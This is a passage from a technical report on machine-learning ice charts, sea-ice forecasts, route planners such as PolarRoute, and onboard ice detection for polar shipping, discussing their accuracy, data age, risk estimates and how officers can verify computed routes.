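In Russia, the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute in St Petersburg uses neural networks to find ridges in images of the Northern Sea Route, the passage along Russia's Arctic coast. Even specialists find ridges hard to spot in satellite images. According to a newspaper report, *Арктические учёные внедрили ИИ для мониторинга ледовой обстановки на Севморпути* (Данилов, 2026), the networks take account of the ridges' shape and surface texture. The system could supply information that the POLARIS formula lacks, but the article contains no error rates, so the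 Russian networks cannot be compared with the others. The institute also combines the images with ice charts, messages from ships and ships' automatically reported positions to make short-term forecasts.

### Whether the stated confidence is reliable

A network can print a percentage beside each label. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that about 800 of every 1,000 pixels labelled with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the pixels into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels:

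calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all pixels in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

In the tests by Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest error, at 0.050, or five percentage points. This method runs the network several times (16 in their tests) with random parts switched off and averages the results. The other networks they trained on radar and radiometer data had errors of about 0.10 to 0.14.

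A calibration error of 0.05, or five percentage points, is a good result, but it is an average. The error would be the same if the network were overconfident by 50 points on a tenth of the map and perfectly calibrated on the rest. It is also measured against the ice services' charts, so even a perfectly calibrated network can be confident and wrong where the analysts misjudged the ice.

The same researchers tried replacing the single label with a list of possible ice types, long enough to contain the charted type about 90% of the time. The lists averaged about four of the eight types. They reflect more accurately what the images can establish, but would leave many navigators with no firm answer. The networks also tended to underpredict thick first-year ice, which is a dangerous error for a ship. This ice made up 15.5% of the ice on the charts, but the networks assigned that label to only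 5.2% to 11.3%.

Maps of uncertainty are most useful near the ice edge. Within 10 kilometres of it, one network's uncertainty matched the services' disagreement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.704 (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). More than 50 kilometres into the ice, the correlation dropped to 0.152. The maps are therefore least reliable as a warning deep in the pack, where it is harder for a ship to turn back and the crew could most use one. A network trained specifically to predict where services would disagree reached a correlation of only 0.236, compared with 0.384 for distance to the ice edge alone. Much of the disagreement may not be visible in the images.

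### How learned forecasts work

Conventional forecasts calculate how wind, currents and temperature will move, freeze or melt the ice. Learned forecasts come from networks trained on past ice maps and weather. The network uses recent conditions to produce a map for a later date without solving the equations of motion. Eayrs, Labe and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Sea Ice Forecasts Depend on Sustained Observations*, write that such systems barely existed ten years ago and now number in the dozens. A calculation that once took days on a supercomputer can run in minutes on a laptop. They also warn that speed and skill do not make a forecast trustworthy, because observations to test it against remain sparse in both polar regions.

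IceNet, an early system, used a U-Net to predict ice concentration up to six months ahead. According to *Frequency-Compensated Network for Daily Arctic Sea Ice Concentration Prediction* (2025), it outperformed the seasonal model of the European weather centre ECMWF. Its forecasts are monthly, as *Hierarchical Information-sharing Convolutional Neural Network for the Prediction of Arctic Sea Ice* (2023) notes, so they can help an operator choose a season but cannot show where the ice will be on a given day. Ubald and Smith, researchers at the British Antarctic Survey, describe sending the forecasts to remote Arctic field camps over slow data links.

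Later developers have worked on forecasts with shorter periods and finer grids. *Data-Driven Short-Term Daily Operational Sea Ice Regional Forecasting* (2022) describes ice concentration data on a 25-kilometre grid as too coarse for navigation. In *MET-AICE v1.0*, Palerme, Röhrs and colleagues (2025) present a machine-learning forecast system that the Norwegian Meteorological Institute runs for the European Arctic. They say that only a few such systems are in operational use.

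IceNest, developed at the South Korean university UNIST with partners in South Korea and Canada, predicts daily ice concentration up to 30 days ahead on a 6.25-kilometre grid. The Korean news report *북극해 '복병' 바다얼음, 30일 앞서 예측한다* (정, 2026) describes how it works. Several networks first produce a 25-kilometre forecast from satellite data, air and sea temperatures and wind. A generative network, trained on past differences between coarse forecasts and more detailed satellite observations, then corrects it region by region. Finally, the program blends the regions into a single map.

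The developers tested IceNest on data from 2020 to 2023, which they had not used for training. In simulated voyages along the route north of Russia from the Bering Sea to the Norwegian Sea, they compared it with a model from the UK Met Office:

| Mean error in predicting | IceNest | UK Met Office model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the navigable season | 4.5 days | 10.75 days |
| End of the navigable season | 2.75 days | 3.5 days |
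| Route length | 88.64 km | 101.32 km |

The improvement at the start of the season would matter to an operator who has to book a ship and crew. But if each year has one opening date, the result rests on four dates, with errors that add up to 18 days for IceNest and 43 for the other model. A single unusual spring could account for much of the difference. At the end of the season, the models' total errors over the four years differ by only three days.

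IceNest does not predict ice thickness or drift, and its developers say real voyages would need both, as well as wave information. Its maps therefore cannot be used to calculate a POLARIS score, which requires ice types. Each grid cell also covers 39 square kilometres, so a cell at 5/10 concentration could have a clear channel along one side or floes throughout.

Researchers are also working on forecasts of other ice properties. *Generative AI models capture realistic sea-ice evolution from days to decades* (2025) introduces GenSIM, which predicts the full state of the Arctic ice in 12-hour steps and reproduces features such as leads and ridges. GenSIM was trained on 20 years of computer simulation, so it may reproduce any faults in the simulation. For drift, *Hierarchical Information-sharing Convolutional Neural Network for the Prediction of Arctic Sea Ice* cites an earlier network with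 mean errors of 2.5 to 3.1 kilometres a day, which is large enough to put a ship on the wrong side of a lead.

### How old the ice information is

Drifting ice makes even a perfect chart wrong within hours. A 25-knot wind can move ice at half a knot, or 6 nautical miles in 12 hours. At that speed, ice crosses an 80-metre pixel in about five minutes, so by the time a detailed machine-made chart reaches the ship, it is far less precise than it looks.

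The relevant age of an ice chart is the time from when the satellite took the image to when the ship reaches the ice. Suppose a satellite records an image at 06:00, the crew receive the chart at 18:00, and the ship arrives at 06:00 the next morning. The image is 12 hours old when the crew receive the chart and 24 hours old when the ship arrives, and the ice may have moved 12 miles. The time of issue can also mislead, because a chart issued this evening may be based on an image from this morning.

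If the wind has been steady, a navigator can correct for part of this movement by shifting the charted ice by the distance and direction that the rule of thumb for wind drift gives. If the true direction differs by 20° in the 12-hour example, the ice will be about 2 miles from its corrected position, which is still a large improvement on the uncorrected chart. The shift cannot show whether a lead has closed or pressure has built up in the meantime.

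When a map is assembled from several images, its parts have different ages. DMI's mosaic of automatic ice maps covers the last few days, with the newest images on top and the age of each image shown in hours. If one image were 4 hours old and its neighbour 40, ice drifting at 0.5 knots would have moved 18 miles between them. The same floes could appear on both sides of the join or on neither. Products that combine data from different instruments can have the same problem within a single image. In the AutoICE data, the radar and radiometer measurements were up to 7 hours apart, long enough for ice to drift 3.5 miles at that speed.

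### What a navigator can check

The display should show the time of the satellite image behind each part of the map and, for a forecast, also the time of the data it started from, so the officer can estimate the drift before relying on a lead or an ice edge. A map without these times doesn't help with choosing a lead, though it may still help with choosing a season.

The officer should also know which instrument the map comes from and whether an analyst has reviewed it. Two maps made from the same radar image can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. A radiometer map gives more independent evidence, unless the program that made the radar map also used the radiometer data. If the radar map shows ice in a windy area where a separate radiometer map shows none, the ice may be false. But the radiometer map is coarser, so it can easily miss a narrow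 strip of floes, and it is least reliable near the coast. The officer also can't infer much about ice type from agreement on concentration, as the comparison of the four services showed.

The crew can sometimes find the cause of a chart error by comparing the chart with what they see from the bridge. Suppose the ship meets the ice edge 5 miles before its charted position. If a 25-knot wind has been blowing the ice towards the ship for ten hours, drift explains the whole difference, and the officer can reasonably shift the nearby ice on the chart by the same amount. If the wind has been light, a current may have moved the ice, or the chart may have been wrong from the start. An original error is more worrying because shifting the ice on the chart will not correct it. The comparison covers only the area the crew can see, and it may be of little use in fog or darkness. The limits of the ship's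 own radar and cameras also restrict it.

Reports from other ships can cover ice beyond the horizon. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Advancing seafarer safety and readiness* (2026) describes Skipa, a tool that helps bridge teams observe, interpret and share ice conditions in real time. Voyage Solutions developed it in a pilot project funded by the foundation. The article also describes a voyage through pack ice to the Rothera research station in Antarctica. The bridge team had the necessary training and charts but did not know what lay beyond the horizon. The ship could proceed safely after a research aircraft flew over the ice ahead. The founder of Voyage Solutions wrote the article, and the voyage illustrates the need for a tool like Skipa but did not test it.

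Данилов reports that in summer 2026 Russia's Arctic institute and the administration of the Northern Sea Route signed an agreement to send captains' ice reports to the institute, which combines them with satellite data to improve short-term forecasts. A captain who compares such a forecast with another ship's report should find out whether the forecast already includes that report. If it does, the report doesn't independently confirm the forecast.

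A ship's ice report goes out of date as quickly as a satellite image, so it needs a time and a position. It should also give the ice concentration and type, along with the reporting ship's ice class, because the master of an unstrengthened ship can learn very little from an icebreaker's report of "easy going".

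## Approving a computed route

Route planners are common on merchant ships, but their designers generally don't have ice in mind, according to The Maritime Executive's *British Antarctic Survey Tests AI Weather Routing For Ice* (2022). In Eye on the Arctic's *AI tool developed for polar shipping to help vessels reduce emissions* (2022), Maria Fox, who led the development of a polar planner at the British Antarctic Survey, compared it with a car's navigation system because both can offer the fastest route or the one that burns the least fuel. However, a polar planner has to build its own network of routes from ice and depth data, while a car's system searches roads that other drivers are already using. The master who approves a polar planner's route may be the first to take a ship along it.

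### How PolarRoute finds a route

Fox's team wrote PolarRoute for the RRS Sir David Attenborough, a British research ship of Polar Class 5. *Autonomous Passage Planning for a Polar Vessel* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, describes the method.

The program first divides the sea into rectangular cells and gives each one average values for ice concentration, depth and current. If the values inside a cell vary a lot, the program splits it into four, and can split those cells again. The result is a mesh with small cells near the ice edge and large ones in the open ocean.

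The program then closes the cells that the ship cannot cross. For the Sir David Attenborough, the researchers closed every cell with an average ice concentration above 80%. But a cell that is half solid ice and half 5/10 ice averages 75% and stays open, even if the solid half blocks the track. The example settings in the British Antarctic Survey's *Vessel Performance Modeller* guide include the same ice limit, a minimum depth of 10 metres, a maximum wave height of 3 metres and zones that the operator can exclude.

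For each open cell, the program estimates how strongly the ice will resist the ship:

R = ½ × k × F^b × ρ × B × h × V² × c^n, where F = V / √(g × h × c)

R is the resistance, ρ the density of the ice, B the ship's beam, h the ice thickness, V the ship's speed, c the ice concentration as a fraction and g the acceleration due to gravity. The constants k, b and n depend on the shape of the hull. For a slender hull, resistance grows with roughly the 2.4th power of concentration, so going from 40% to 80% ice at the same speed multiplies the resistance by about 5.3.

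The researchers derived the planner's limit for this force from the ship's specified ability to break level ice 1 metre thick at 3 knots. In each cell, the planner lowers the speed until the resistance is within that limit. Once a ship is at the limit, an increase in ice concentration from 60% to 80% cuts its permitted speed by nearly half.

Ice thickness also affects resistance, but satellites cannot measure it directly in Antarctic sea ice, so the planner uses coarse typical values. If the planner uses 0.8 metres and the ice is 1.2 metres thick, resistance will be 77% higher than planned at the same speed.

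Fuel use follows from speed and resistance. The researchers fitted this formula to summary figures for the ship, with fuel in tonnes a day, speed in knots and resistance in kilonewtons:

fuel = 0.113V² − 0.132V + 0.003R² + 0.042R + 6

In open water at 13 knots, the formula gives a fuel consumption of 23.4 tonnes a day. At 6 knots against 50 kilonewtons of ice resistance, the ship burns only 18.9 tonnes a day, but about 75% more fuel per mile.

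Once every cell has a value, such as travel time, the program uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total. The algorithm always continues from the unexplored place with the lowest total so far. Suppose cell A is 2 hours from the start and cell B is 3 hours away, and the destination is another 6 hours from A or 4 from B. The algorithm continues from A first and records a total of 8 hours, then continues from B and replaces the 8 with 7. It can stop there because no unexplored path takes less than 7 hours. The result is the best path in the mesh for the values assigned to its cells.

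The planner also has to decide where to cross the edge between neighbouring cells. Without a current, the travel time between the centres of two cells that lie side by side is

t = √(x² + y²) / s₁ + √(a² + (Y − y)²) / s₂

Here x and a are half the widths of the two cells, s₁ and s₂ are the ship's speeds in them, Y is the north-south distance between their centres, and y is the crossing point. The program adjusts y to minimize the travel time. If ice slows the ship in one cell, the best crossing point usually gives the ship a longer leg in the faster cell.

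A path through the centres of cells zigzags, and in large cells the detours can add hundreds of kilometres. PolarRoute therefore smooths the path by moving the crossing points, without entering closed cells or ice much heavier than that on the original path. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, smoothing cut travel time by 6.12% on average. The master sees the smoothed track, which is no longer guaranteed to be the best available.

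### How the routes performed in tests

For PolarRoute, Smith and colleagues averaged the ice concentration over a period of days and used that average for the entire voyage, so the ice data went out of date as the ship travelled. To measure the effect, they compared the planned routes with the original satellite data for the day the ship would reach each point. They counted a violation wherever the route came close to ice above the 80% limit.

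On a route from Marguerite Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, to a site in the eastern Weddell Sea, 3.6% of the points were in violation with 7-day averages and 4.4% with 28-day averages. After testing many routes, the researchers chose 14-day averages, a period longer than most of the voyages.

Even at a violation rate of 3.6%, a route can include a closed passage, and one is enough to stop a ship. The researchers placed the points 10 kilometres apart, so a 2,000-kilometre route has about 200 points, of which about seven would be in violation. They propose rebuilding the mesh and the route whenever observations or forecasts change.

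Whoever approves a route still needs to check the age of the mesh. British Antarctic Survey's *How PolarRoute-server works* describes a server that computes a route on request from a mesh prepared separately, so a new route can be based on old ice data.

Comparisons with other planners were less exact. PolarRoute's smoothed route between two Indian research stations in Antarctica took 4.67 days, about 0.8 days less than a route from an earlier planner. But the earlier planner accounted for wind and PolarRoute did not, which could explain some of the difference. In the Baltic, Smith and colleagues compared their route from Kemi to a point near Stockholm with the track of an experienced seafarer. The two were similar, but the seafarer had clearly used information that PolarRoute lacked, possibly the location of shipping lanes.

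The British Antarctic Survey installed the software on the Sir David Attenborough in November 2022 for testing in Antarctica, according to Polar Journal. Its *PolarRoute* page offers version 1.1.10 of the program under an open licence but has no results from voyages, so the main public evidence for the quality of the routes is still the computer tests of 2022.

The German Aerospace Center's *Pilot project provides automated shipping routes through drifting sea ice* describes how the center combined new satellite radar images with predictions of ice drift for the next 72 hours, at a resolution of 160 metres. The University of Bremen used the data to compute routes, which an app delivered to the bridge of the research icebreaker Polarstern. The routes account for ice movement during the passage, but errors in the drift forecast carry over into them.

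### Including the risk of besetting

The fastest route can depend on a risk that the planner leaves out. Smith and colleagues used PolarRoute to plan a route from Marguerite Bay to the Falkland Islands with stops for two experiments. The fastest route required breaking ice through a narrow channel called the Gullet. The route that used the least fuel went around Adelaide Island, took 3.1 hours longer and saved 7.2 tonnes. Neither calculation included the chance that the ship would become beset, which the researchers left for future work. The survey's published example settings also contain no value for it.

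Suppose a ship can reach port by a direct route through heavy ice or by a detour around most of it, and that a besetting would hold it for 72 hours:

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Time without besetting | 20 hours | 26 hours |
| Chance of besetting | 15% | 1% |
| Time with besetting | 92 hours | 98 hours |
| Average time | 30.8 hours | 26.7 hours |

The average time is the time without besetting plus the chance of besetting multiplied by 72 hours. For the direct route, that is 20 + (0.15 × 72) = 30.8 hours. A planner that includes besetting chooses the detour, but it would choose the direct route if it compared only the times without besetting, which are 20 and 26 hours.

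If a besetting lasts 72 hours, the direct route is faster on average until the chance of besetting on it reaches about 9%, since 20 + (0.093 × 72) = 26.7. If the planner estimated this risk at 8% when it was 15%, it would choose the direct route and predict an average of 25.8 hours, five hours too few. At the original risks, the direct route becomes faster on average if a besetting lasts less than about 43 hours, as it might with an icebreaker nearby.

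A crew may struggle to notice such an error from experience. If each passage on the direct route carries a 15% risk, ten in a row still have a 20% chance of going well, each saving six hours. The average time also leaves out harm other than delay. A beset ship may drift towards a shoal, or ice pressure may damage its hull. A master can reasonably refuse a route with a better average time because the bad outcome is unacceptable, so the planner should let users set a maximum risk as well as a cost per hour.

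### Why planners favour underestimated risks

Estimates of risk can be right on average and still be too low for the route that a planner chooses. Suppose five routes are equally long and each has a true besetting risk of 10%. For each route, the program's estimate is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 15%, independently of the others, so the estimates are correct on average. But the planner chooses the route with the lowest estimate, and there is an 87% chance that at least one estimate is 5%. The average estimate for the chosen route is therefore 5.7%, while its true risk is still 10%. If a besetting lasts 72 hours, the predicted delay averages 4.1 hours, while the true average is 7.2 hours.

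Errors in an ice map have the same effect. If a network labels a patch of old ice as first-year ice, the patch appears easier to cross than the correctly labelled ice around it, so the planner is more likely to route the ship through it. If the network instead labels easy ice as dangerous, the planner avoids that area, which makes the voyage longer. The map therefore tends to be less accurate along the chosen track than it is overall.

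The effect is small when the differences between routes are much larger than the errors in the estimates. An error of five percentage points will not make a 30% risk look better than a 1% risk. The effect matters most when many routes score about the same, as they may in a wide ice field with a fine mesh. Neighbouring cells often share an error, so thousands of tracks may amount to only a few independent choices, which weakens the effect. But a shared error can also make an entire false passage look safe.

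An officer can check a computed route by asking why the program ranked it above nearby alternatives. If most of its advantage comes from one patch of apparently light ice, the officer needs to check that patch against other evidence. The program can also raise the estimated risk there and repeat the search. If a small increase produces a different route, the recommendation depends on an estimate that may not be accurate enough to support it.

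### Models of icebreaker assistance

A planner that accounts for besetting needs an estimate of how likely it is. Researchers in the Baltic have developed models for a related question, whether a merchant ship will need an icebreaker's help. Icebreaker captains make this judgment from experience. Aalto University's *Charting the Future of Winter Navigation* says that preserving the expertise of experienced ice navigators has become urgent because their numbers are declining.

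Liu, Asad and Musharraf (2026), in *Explainable Decision Support for Icebreaker Assistance Estimation*, used records from January and February of 2011 (a severe winter), 2018 (a typical one) and 2020 (a mild one). Their model takes the thickness and concentration of level, ridged and rafted ice, the wind, and the ship's position, length, type and ice class, and gives a probability that the ship needs assistance.

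The model is a neural network built from layers of decision trees. In an earlier study, a model with the same design improved accuracy by 10.7% and the F1 score by 58.8% over logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings people can read from its coefficients. The two gains could differ this much if most ships in such records sail independently, because a model can then be accurate overall while missing many of the ships that need help.

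To explain the network's answers, Liu and colleagues added SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs:

predicted probability ≈ average prediction + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

A positive contribution raises the probability of assistance and a negative one lowers it. SHAP explains a model that is already trained, so adding it does not reduce accuracy. Readers can therefore get an explanation without using the less accurate logistic regression.

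The researchers also grouped most measurements into ranges to bring the explanations closer to the way people judge ice, which could have reduced accuracy. For example, the model treats level ice of 42 centimetres and 58 centimetres as the same thickness. They report 95.6% accuracy on the training data and similar results on the test data, but they do not compare the model with and without this grouping. They chose the test data at random from the same three winters as the training data. If positions from one voyage ended up in both sets, the test was easier than predicting a new winter.

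The explanations need careful reading because longitude and latitude were among the strongest influences on the predictions. Liu and colleagues treat position as a stand-in for factors missing from the data, such as traffic corridors and usual icebreaker practice. In one voyage, the probability of assistance rose from 47.9% to 53.3% between two neighbouring points, mainly because of the ship's position, and the prediction changed from independent navigation to assistance. A captain who sees this explanation learns that ships in the area have often had help, but not whether the ice ahead has become harder to cross.

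The researchers checked the explanations by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring how much the model's performance fell. The ice inputs were important in both this test and the SHAP rankings, which is good evidence that SHAP describes what the model relies on. The test does not show whether the model relies on the right things, and the study did not compare the explanations with icebreaker captains' reasons.

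A planner should use the model's probability and not just its yes-or-no answer. With a 50% cut-off, a 15% risk and a 1% risk would both appear as "independent", although the difference between them decides the route in the earlier example. An icebreaker may also escort a ship before it gets stuck, so assistance does not always mean that a ship was beset. A planner would therefore need to know how often unescorted ships become beset and how long they wait for help.

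### When a good route through ice is too shallow

A route planner can send a ship into poorly surveyed water to avoid ice. Suppose ice covers the usual channel through a strait, but the water to one side is open. A route through the open water would meet the least ice and take the least time and fuel. If the program treats missing depth data as deep water, or fills the gaps from distant soundings, it will favor this detour without accounting for the uncertain depth.

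To account for depth in PolarRoute, Smith and colleagues used GEBCO, a global model of the seabed and land, and closed areas shallower than a chosen limit. But this only excludes shallow water that appears in the depth data. The method of splitting cells has the same weakness. Varying depths within a cell can cause a split, but a shoal missing from the data cannot.

Large grid cells add to the problem. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) applied both depth and ice limits to a route between Europe and Asia. On a half-degree grid, requiring a minimum depth of 20 to 50 metres closed up to about 15% of the sea area. Half a degree of latitude is 30 nautical miles, so a grid like this can help compare routes but cannot show that a particular track is deep enough.

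Two cargo ships hit uncharted shoals in the Canadian Arctic two weeks apart in 2025. The Rosaire A. Desgagnés ran aground in Pelly Bay on 23 August and floated free at high tide the next morning, according to *Marine transportation safety investigation M25C0219*, a page from Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB). The Thamesborg ran aground in Franklin Strait on 6 September with 17 people on board. The TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation M25C0241* records significant damage and flooding in several compartments, but no injuries or pollution.

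The Thamesborg was sailing from China to Quebec when it ran aground in 2025. Salvors moved more than 5,000 tons of cargo to other ships and refloated it in early October (Humpert, 2026, *‘Thamesborg’ Completes Arctic Northwest Passage After Last Year’s Grounding*). gCaptain's *Cargoship Thamesborg Arrives in Eastern Canada After 10 Week Odyssey* reports that some Arctic shipping experts suggested the ship had passed east of the established corridor. In August 2026, it sailed through the strait again on a track farther west.

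The investigation was still open in August 2026, and the owner said the precise cause was undetermined. The role of the Thamesborg's charts, echo sounder and any planning software is therefore unknown, as is whether ice influenced its track. The role of the equipment on the Rosaire A. Desgagnés is also unknown. The two groundings are evidence of how dangerous poorly surveyed water can be, but not that a route planner sent either ship there.

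The Australian icebreaker Nuyina ran aground near Heard Island, in the sub-Antarctic, in October 2025 while moving between work sites close to shore. gCaptain's *ATSB Preliminary Report Sheds Light on Research Icebreaker's Grounding Off Heard Island* (2026) summarises the Australian investigators' account. The master had planned a route on the electronic chart display in the aft part of the bridge, but it did not appear on the forward display the officers were using to navigate. While the master tried to fix this, the second officer followed a bearing line left over from earlier drone work. The line led between a charted bank and an area without charted depths.

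The crew had switched off the navigational echo sounders so that they would not interfere with a survey sonar. The sonar had no link to the chart display and could not set off a shallow-water alarm, so its depth measurements reached the bridge only through its operator, who warned of about 15 metres of water and then of a rapidly rising seabed. The master ordered the engines stopped and then slow astern, but the ship touched bottom moments later. The preliminary report also notes that the planned route was missing from the display in use, but it contains no findings about the cause of the grounding.

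When a chart shows a planned route through ice, it should mark unsurveyed water with its own colour or warning. The route-planning software should avoid this water by default, but let the master allow routes through a particular area after checking the available soundings. It should then show how much time or fuel the ship saves by going there. Excluding all unsurveyed water would be safer, but it would leave few routes in much of the Canadian Arctic.

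### What approval must include

Section 16.4.1 of the MASS Code requires both the master's approval and verification before anyone uses or changes a voyage plan. The Code does not bind the master of an ordinary ship with planning software, but the rule is still a sensible standard on such ships, because a master who approves a track without checking it is only accepting the program's assumptions.

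To verify a computed route, the master or a responsible officer needs to be able to check at least the following:

| What to check | What the planner should show |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether it minimised time, fuel or another cost, and any limits on risk |
| Ship | The ice class, draught, speed limits and other settings it used |
| Ice | The source and time of the data on each leg, and the worst POLARIS score along the track |
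| Besetting | The chance and duration it assumed, or a clear statement that it left besetting out |
| Depth | The least charted depth on each leg and the quality of the survey |
| Alternatives | A route that avoids the most doubtful leg, with the extra time and fuel |
| Way out | The last place where the ship can safely turn back |

The worst leg needs separate attention because an average over the whole route can hide it. A 300-mile route may have excellent conditions for 295 miles and a closed passage in the last five. The usual check of depths on large-scale charts should also cover the water on either side of the track, where the ship may have to turn to avoid ice.

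Planning software can also move waypoints. The British Antarctic Survey's *Route planning* guide describes a setting that moves a waypoint from an inaccessible area to the nearest accessible place. This prevents a failed search, but the new point may be on the wrong side of an island or outside a surveyed channel. The planner should show both positions and prompt the officer to confirm the move.

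An alternative route gives the officer something to compare with the recommended one. If the recommended route saves 20 minutes by crossing a doubtful area, the ship loses little time by refusing it, but if it saves two days, the crew may have good reason to seek another satellite image or a report from a nearby ship before deciding. The alternative should differ in a way that matters, because a second track half a mile from the first, through the same uncertain ice, offers little choice.

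A program that recalculates the route every six hours would need approval 20 times on a five-day voyage, and a busy officer might soon accept the changes without reading them. The software should keep following the approved plan until the master approves another. It can make fewer requests by not proposing changes that save very little, but it should warn at once if new data make the approved route unsafe. Each proposal should show the old and new tracks together, mark the legs that differ, and state which data caused the change.

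The approval should also have limits. A master might approve a route on condition that the ice edge is within 5 miles of its forecast position, visibility stays above 2 miles and the ship reaches the strait before a certain hour. If any condition fails, the officer of the watch has a clear reason to slow down, call the master or turn back while there is still room. Before the ship starts the route, the officer should check that the display used for steering shows the approved version and that the depth alarms work.

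## Steering through ice with automated advice or control

An approved route can guide a ship around an island but not around individual floes, because even detailed ice maps have pixels tens of metres wide and the ice has usually moved by the time the ship arrives. Over the last few kilometres before the ice, the officer steers by what the lookouts and the ship's own sensors detect. Software can warn about dangerous ice or speed, suggest a manoeuvre, or plan a path between the floes and steer the ship along it.

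### What the ship's sensors detect

Marine radar works in darkness and fog and covers several miles, but it often misses small objects. Zardoua (2022), in *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking*, attributes this to the weak echoes of small targets and the clutter from waves. The explanation concerns small boats, but it also fits growlers, which are small and smooth. An officer who turns up the clutter filter may remove a growler's echo along with those of the waves.

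Some radars can separate a target from the waves by its Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the target moves towards or away from the ship. Zardoua explains that this method fails when the shifts of the target and the waves overlap. A speedboat may stand out, but a growler drifts with the water, so its shift probably overlaps with that of the waves.

An ice radar is a marine radar with extra processing to show floes, ridges and leads more clearly. One technique averages the echoes from successive turns of the antenna. This weakens wave echoes, which change from turn to turn, but preserves the echoes of floes. It also weakens the echo of a growler that wave crests hide on half the turns.

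Cameras record enough detail to distinguish many forms of ice, but they need light and clear air. According to *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* (2020), heavy rain, fog, changing light and camera shake can increase false detections. Thermal imagers measure infrared radiation, so they can show ice at night if it looks warmer or colder than the sea. The contrast may be slight when both are near freezing, and fog weakens the signal.

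Adding sensors helps less when they fail in the same conditions. Suppose a lookout and a camera each miss 10% of growlers. Only 1% of growlers would go undetected if the misses were unrelated, but that share could approach 10% if both miss growlers mostly in fog.

The crew also need to know how far away the ice is. A program with a single camera can estimate this from how far below the horizon an object appears. For a camera 20 metres above the water, a growler half a nautical mile (926 metres) ahead is about 1.2° below the horizontal. If the program misplaces the horizon by 0.2°, it will put the growler at about 800 or 1,100 metres. Earlier horizon-finding methods were largely designed for open sea, so *IceHorizon* (2026) presents a labelled collection of ship and drone video from icy waters.

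Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views. *Three-dimensional imaging of waves and floe sizes in the marginal ice zone* (2021) describes a pair mounted 4 metres apart on an icebreaker, about 34 metres above the water, and a program that measured floes in the recorded images. The method worked on a full-size ship in heavy weather, but only in daylight, on one day, and with the cameras pointing to port.

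### Alerts about ice and speed

Officers need help choosing a speed partly because the rules leave gaps. Under the Polar Code, a ship's manual should contain guidance on low speeds near hazardous ice. Kim and Skjetne (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence for ship speed management during navigation in the Arctic* that it is unclear what counts as hazardous or who decides. POLARIS sets no speed limit when the score is zero or higher. Some ships carry an ice passport, which lists calculated speed limits for different ice conditions, but the speed set for a convoy may exceed the limit in the ship's manual.

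Kim and Skjetne describe four systems that use a ship's own sensors to supply the missing information:

| Sensors | What the program reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marine radar and satellite positioning | Speed and direction of ice drift, 0.5 to 6 nautical miles from the ship | Comparison with six drift beacons on the ice |
| Accelerometers in the hull | Open water, broken ice, close ice or very close ice | Data from an icebreaker's passage |
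| Camera | The form of ice in an image, from nine classes | Comparison with human experts and novices |
| Camera | A label for every pixel, such as level ice, water or sky | Trials on recorded images |

The image classifiers may outperform both experts and novices in good visibility, but people could most use help in fog, snow and darkness, when they identify ice slightly less well. The classifiers' nine classes include icebergs and several kinds of floe but not growlers. Bridge cameras also tend to be low-resolution and poorly positioned. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested any of the four systems in real ship operations.

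The accelerometers respond only once ice is hitting the hull. That is too late to avoid the first piece, but their readings could show that the ice has become heavier than the chart indicated. If the vibrations fit two ice conditions equally well, the program reports the more severe one. The drift program reads the picture on the radar display, so an officer who changes the display settings can disrupt its measurements, perhaps without realizing it.

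Kim and Skjetne suggest that some of these systems could warn an officer who is approaching dangerous ice too fast. How much time the warning gives depends on the detection distance and the ship's speed. Suppose the crew and ship need four minutes to get clear after an alert. If the system detects growlers at half a nautical mile, the ship can go no faster than 7.5 knots. At 12 knots, the alert would come a minute and a half too late.

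A program could warn the officer about the ship's speed before detecting any ice. If waves have reduced the detection distance to half a mile, it would advise staying below 7.5 knots. The advice depends on an accurate estimate of detection distance, which the officer can check against the range at which small objects appear.

A growler alert would not prevent a ship from getting stuck in ice. In 2019, 16 passengers had to be evacuated from the expedition ship Malmö after it got stuck in the Hinlopen Strait, Svalbard. Kim and Skjetne propose investigating whether radar measurements of ice drift can also reveal ice compression. If so, a system might warn the crew, while they can still leave, that floes on both sides of the ship are moving towards each other.

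### How often an alarm is real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a ship meets one dangerous piece of ice per 100 hours, the system detects 95% of such pieces, and it also gives a false alarm every two hours. In 100 hours, the crew will hear an average of 0.95 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 50) = 1.9%

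Improving the detection rate barely changes this. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as these illustrative figures show:

| Detection rate | One false alarm every | Real alarms | Average time between missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 hours | 1 in 54 | 2,000 hours |
| 99% | 2 hours | 1 in 52 | 10,000 hours |
| 95% | 20 hours | 1 in 6 | 2,000 hours |
| 70% | 20 hours | 1 in 8 | 333 hours |

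Developers can often reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more ice. The detector in the last row could still be safer than the one in the first. If officers grow tired of the 95% detector's false alarms and act on only half of all its alarms, real ones included, they act on 47.5% of the hazards. With the 70% detector, they act on 70% of the hazards if they respond to every alarm.

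An average rate also does not show when the false alarms occur. A system that averages one every two hours over a voyage may give none in calm water and one every few minutes in a gale, when waves fill the radar picture and growlers are hardest to see. A test in calm weather would not show the higher rate.

An alarm should come with the evidence for it, such as the camera image or radar echo, and the object's bearing and distance. The officer can then look in the right direction and judge the alarm within seconds. The software could also wait until two sensors agree, which would remove many false alarms but suppress warnings about growlers that only one sensor detects. When the officer cannot confirm an alarm in fog, slowing down is reasonable even if the chance that the alarm is real is only one in 54, because a few minutes' delay is minor compared with a hole in the hull. Slowing down becomes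 harder to justify if the alarm sounds every ten minutes.

### Advice built from captains' knowledge

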